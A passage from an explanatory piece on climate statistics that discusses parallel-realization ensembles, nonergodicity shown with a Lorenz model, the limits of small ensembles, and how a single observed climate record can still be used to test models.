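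Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2015), in *Probabilistic Concepts in a Changing Climate*, argue that a single record can reveal the probabilities over all possible histories only when the outside influences are constant or periodic, and that even then the record must be infinitely long. Werndl (2014), in *Definitions of climate and climate change under varying external conditions*, objects to a definition that could rescue the older approach, in which climate is the long-run behaviour that would occur if outside conditions stayed fixed. Such definitions may be empirically void, she argues, because the conditions never stay fixed. In some cases a scientist can safely replace a varying influence with its average. *Nonautonomous modelling in Energy Balance Models of climate* (2025) works out when this is reasonable in a very simple model of the Earth's temperature, though even there it is not always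 reasonable.

### Parallel climate histories

Tél, Bódai and colleagues (2019), in *The Theory of Parallel Climate Realizations*, propose a definition of climate that does not use time averages. They imagine many copies of the Earth that obey the same physical laws and receive the same sunlight and greenhouse gases, but start from different weather. Small differences between the copies grow, so their weather soon diverges. After a while, the distribution of weather across the copies no longer depends on how they started. The climate in a given year is then defined as that year's distribution. Tél and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 1978 paper by Leith.

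Nobody can observe these copies, but scientists can simulate them. Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2016), in *Quantifying Nonergodicity in Nonautonomous Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, used a model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with just three variables, one for the strength of the westerly winds and two for the storms that carry heat towards the pole. They ran it a million times from different starting points. The temperature contrast between equator and pole was steady until year 0 and then fell, imitating global warming. For each run they calculated

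mismatch = (average over τ years of that run, centred on year t) − (average over all runs in year t).

While the climate was steady, the mismatches averaged to zero across the runs, and their spread shrank in proportion to 1/√τ. In year 76 of the changing climate, their average was not zero. For one of the storm variables, it rose to about 0.2 as the window grew to 25 years, and to about 0.25 for much longer windows. This is large, because the average of the variable over all runs typically moved within a band 0.5 wide. Short windows gave noisy estimates and long windows gave outdated ones, and no window length made the expected error small.

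This mismatch is probably smaller in the real climate. Tél and colleagues note that the average over all runs jumps around in Lorenz's model because it has so few variables, whereas in larger models it changes smoothly. A 30-year average follows a smooth change more closely. But in larger models, a single history can still differ greatly from the average over all runs. In one model, run 40 times, carbon dioxide doubled over a century. Halfway through, the annual temperature in the Carpathian Basin in central Europe ranged from 2 to 6 °C across the runs, with an average of 3.8 °C. Even in that model's steady climate, a time average must cover about 200 years to come within 0.1 °C of the average over all runs.

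Relationships between places can change too. The pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores affects winters around the Mediterranean. In the same model, its correlation with Mediterranean winter temperature practically disappeared after carbon dioxide doubled, while its correlation with rainfall stayed about the same. Someone who calculated a single temperature correlation from the whole record would have missed the change.

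The method also works with real fluids. *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate* (2017) describes a laboratory version in which experimenters simulated climate change by changing the temperature contrast across a rotating tank of water. They made the same change in each of nine runs, according to Tél and colleagues.

### Limits of the simulated histories

Most simulated ensembles from large climate models have only 10 to 100 runs, and *On predicting climate under climate change* finds that small ensembles can mislead, especially when the climate is changing. The runs also take time to become independent of their starting states. In *Topological modes of variability of the wind-driven ocean circulation* (2025), 150,000 runs of a simple ocean model took 66 years to settle into a common distribution, which then repeated about every 30 years. The deep ocean takes far longer. *The evolution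 of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing* studies climate distributions that still depend on the starting state. These may be what a forecaster wants for the next few decades, since the real ocean is in one particular state.

An average over parallel histories can also fail to describe any of them. In *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019), some model runs freeze over and the others stay warm. The average temperature lies between the two groups and almost never occurs. An observer in a warm run would see no frozen years, so she could not learn from her record how likely the Earth had been to freeze.

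### What one climate record can still teach

Scientists still need the real record, because a simulation gives the model's probabilities, which may not be the Earth's. If the model is right, the Earth's history is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones. With 40 runs, the chance that the Earth's temperature in a given year falls outside their range is then 2 in 41, or about 5 per cent. If this happens much more often than that across different years and regions, scientists have reason to doubt the model, though neighbouring years and regions are not independent tests.

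Scientists can also try to remove the drift and study what is left, much as an economist divides each day's wealth by the previous day's. Deser (2022) reviews two ways of using observations to separate human influence from natural variability in regional trends. *Observational large ensembles* combine an estimated trend with reshuffled versions of the observed fluctuations to produce alternative histories. *Dynamical adjustment* estimates how much of a temperature change came from shifts in the winds and subtracts it. Reshuffling past fluctuations assumes that the fluctuations themselves have not changed much, and the Mediterranean example shows that this assumption is not always safe.

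Scientists depend mainly on physics to estimate the probabilities of a climate that has not occurred before. The equations for moving air and for the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide are the same at 420 parts per million as at 320, and physicists have tested them in repeatable experiments. So climate science still relies on a time symmetry, but in the physical laws rather than in the statistics of the weather. Economists have no equally well-tested equations to use when an economy changes. But climate models also contain some approximations, particularly for clouds, that scientists have adjusted to fit recent observations. These could become less accurate as the climate moves away from recorded conditions.
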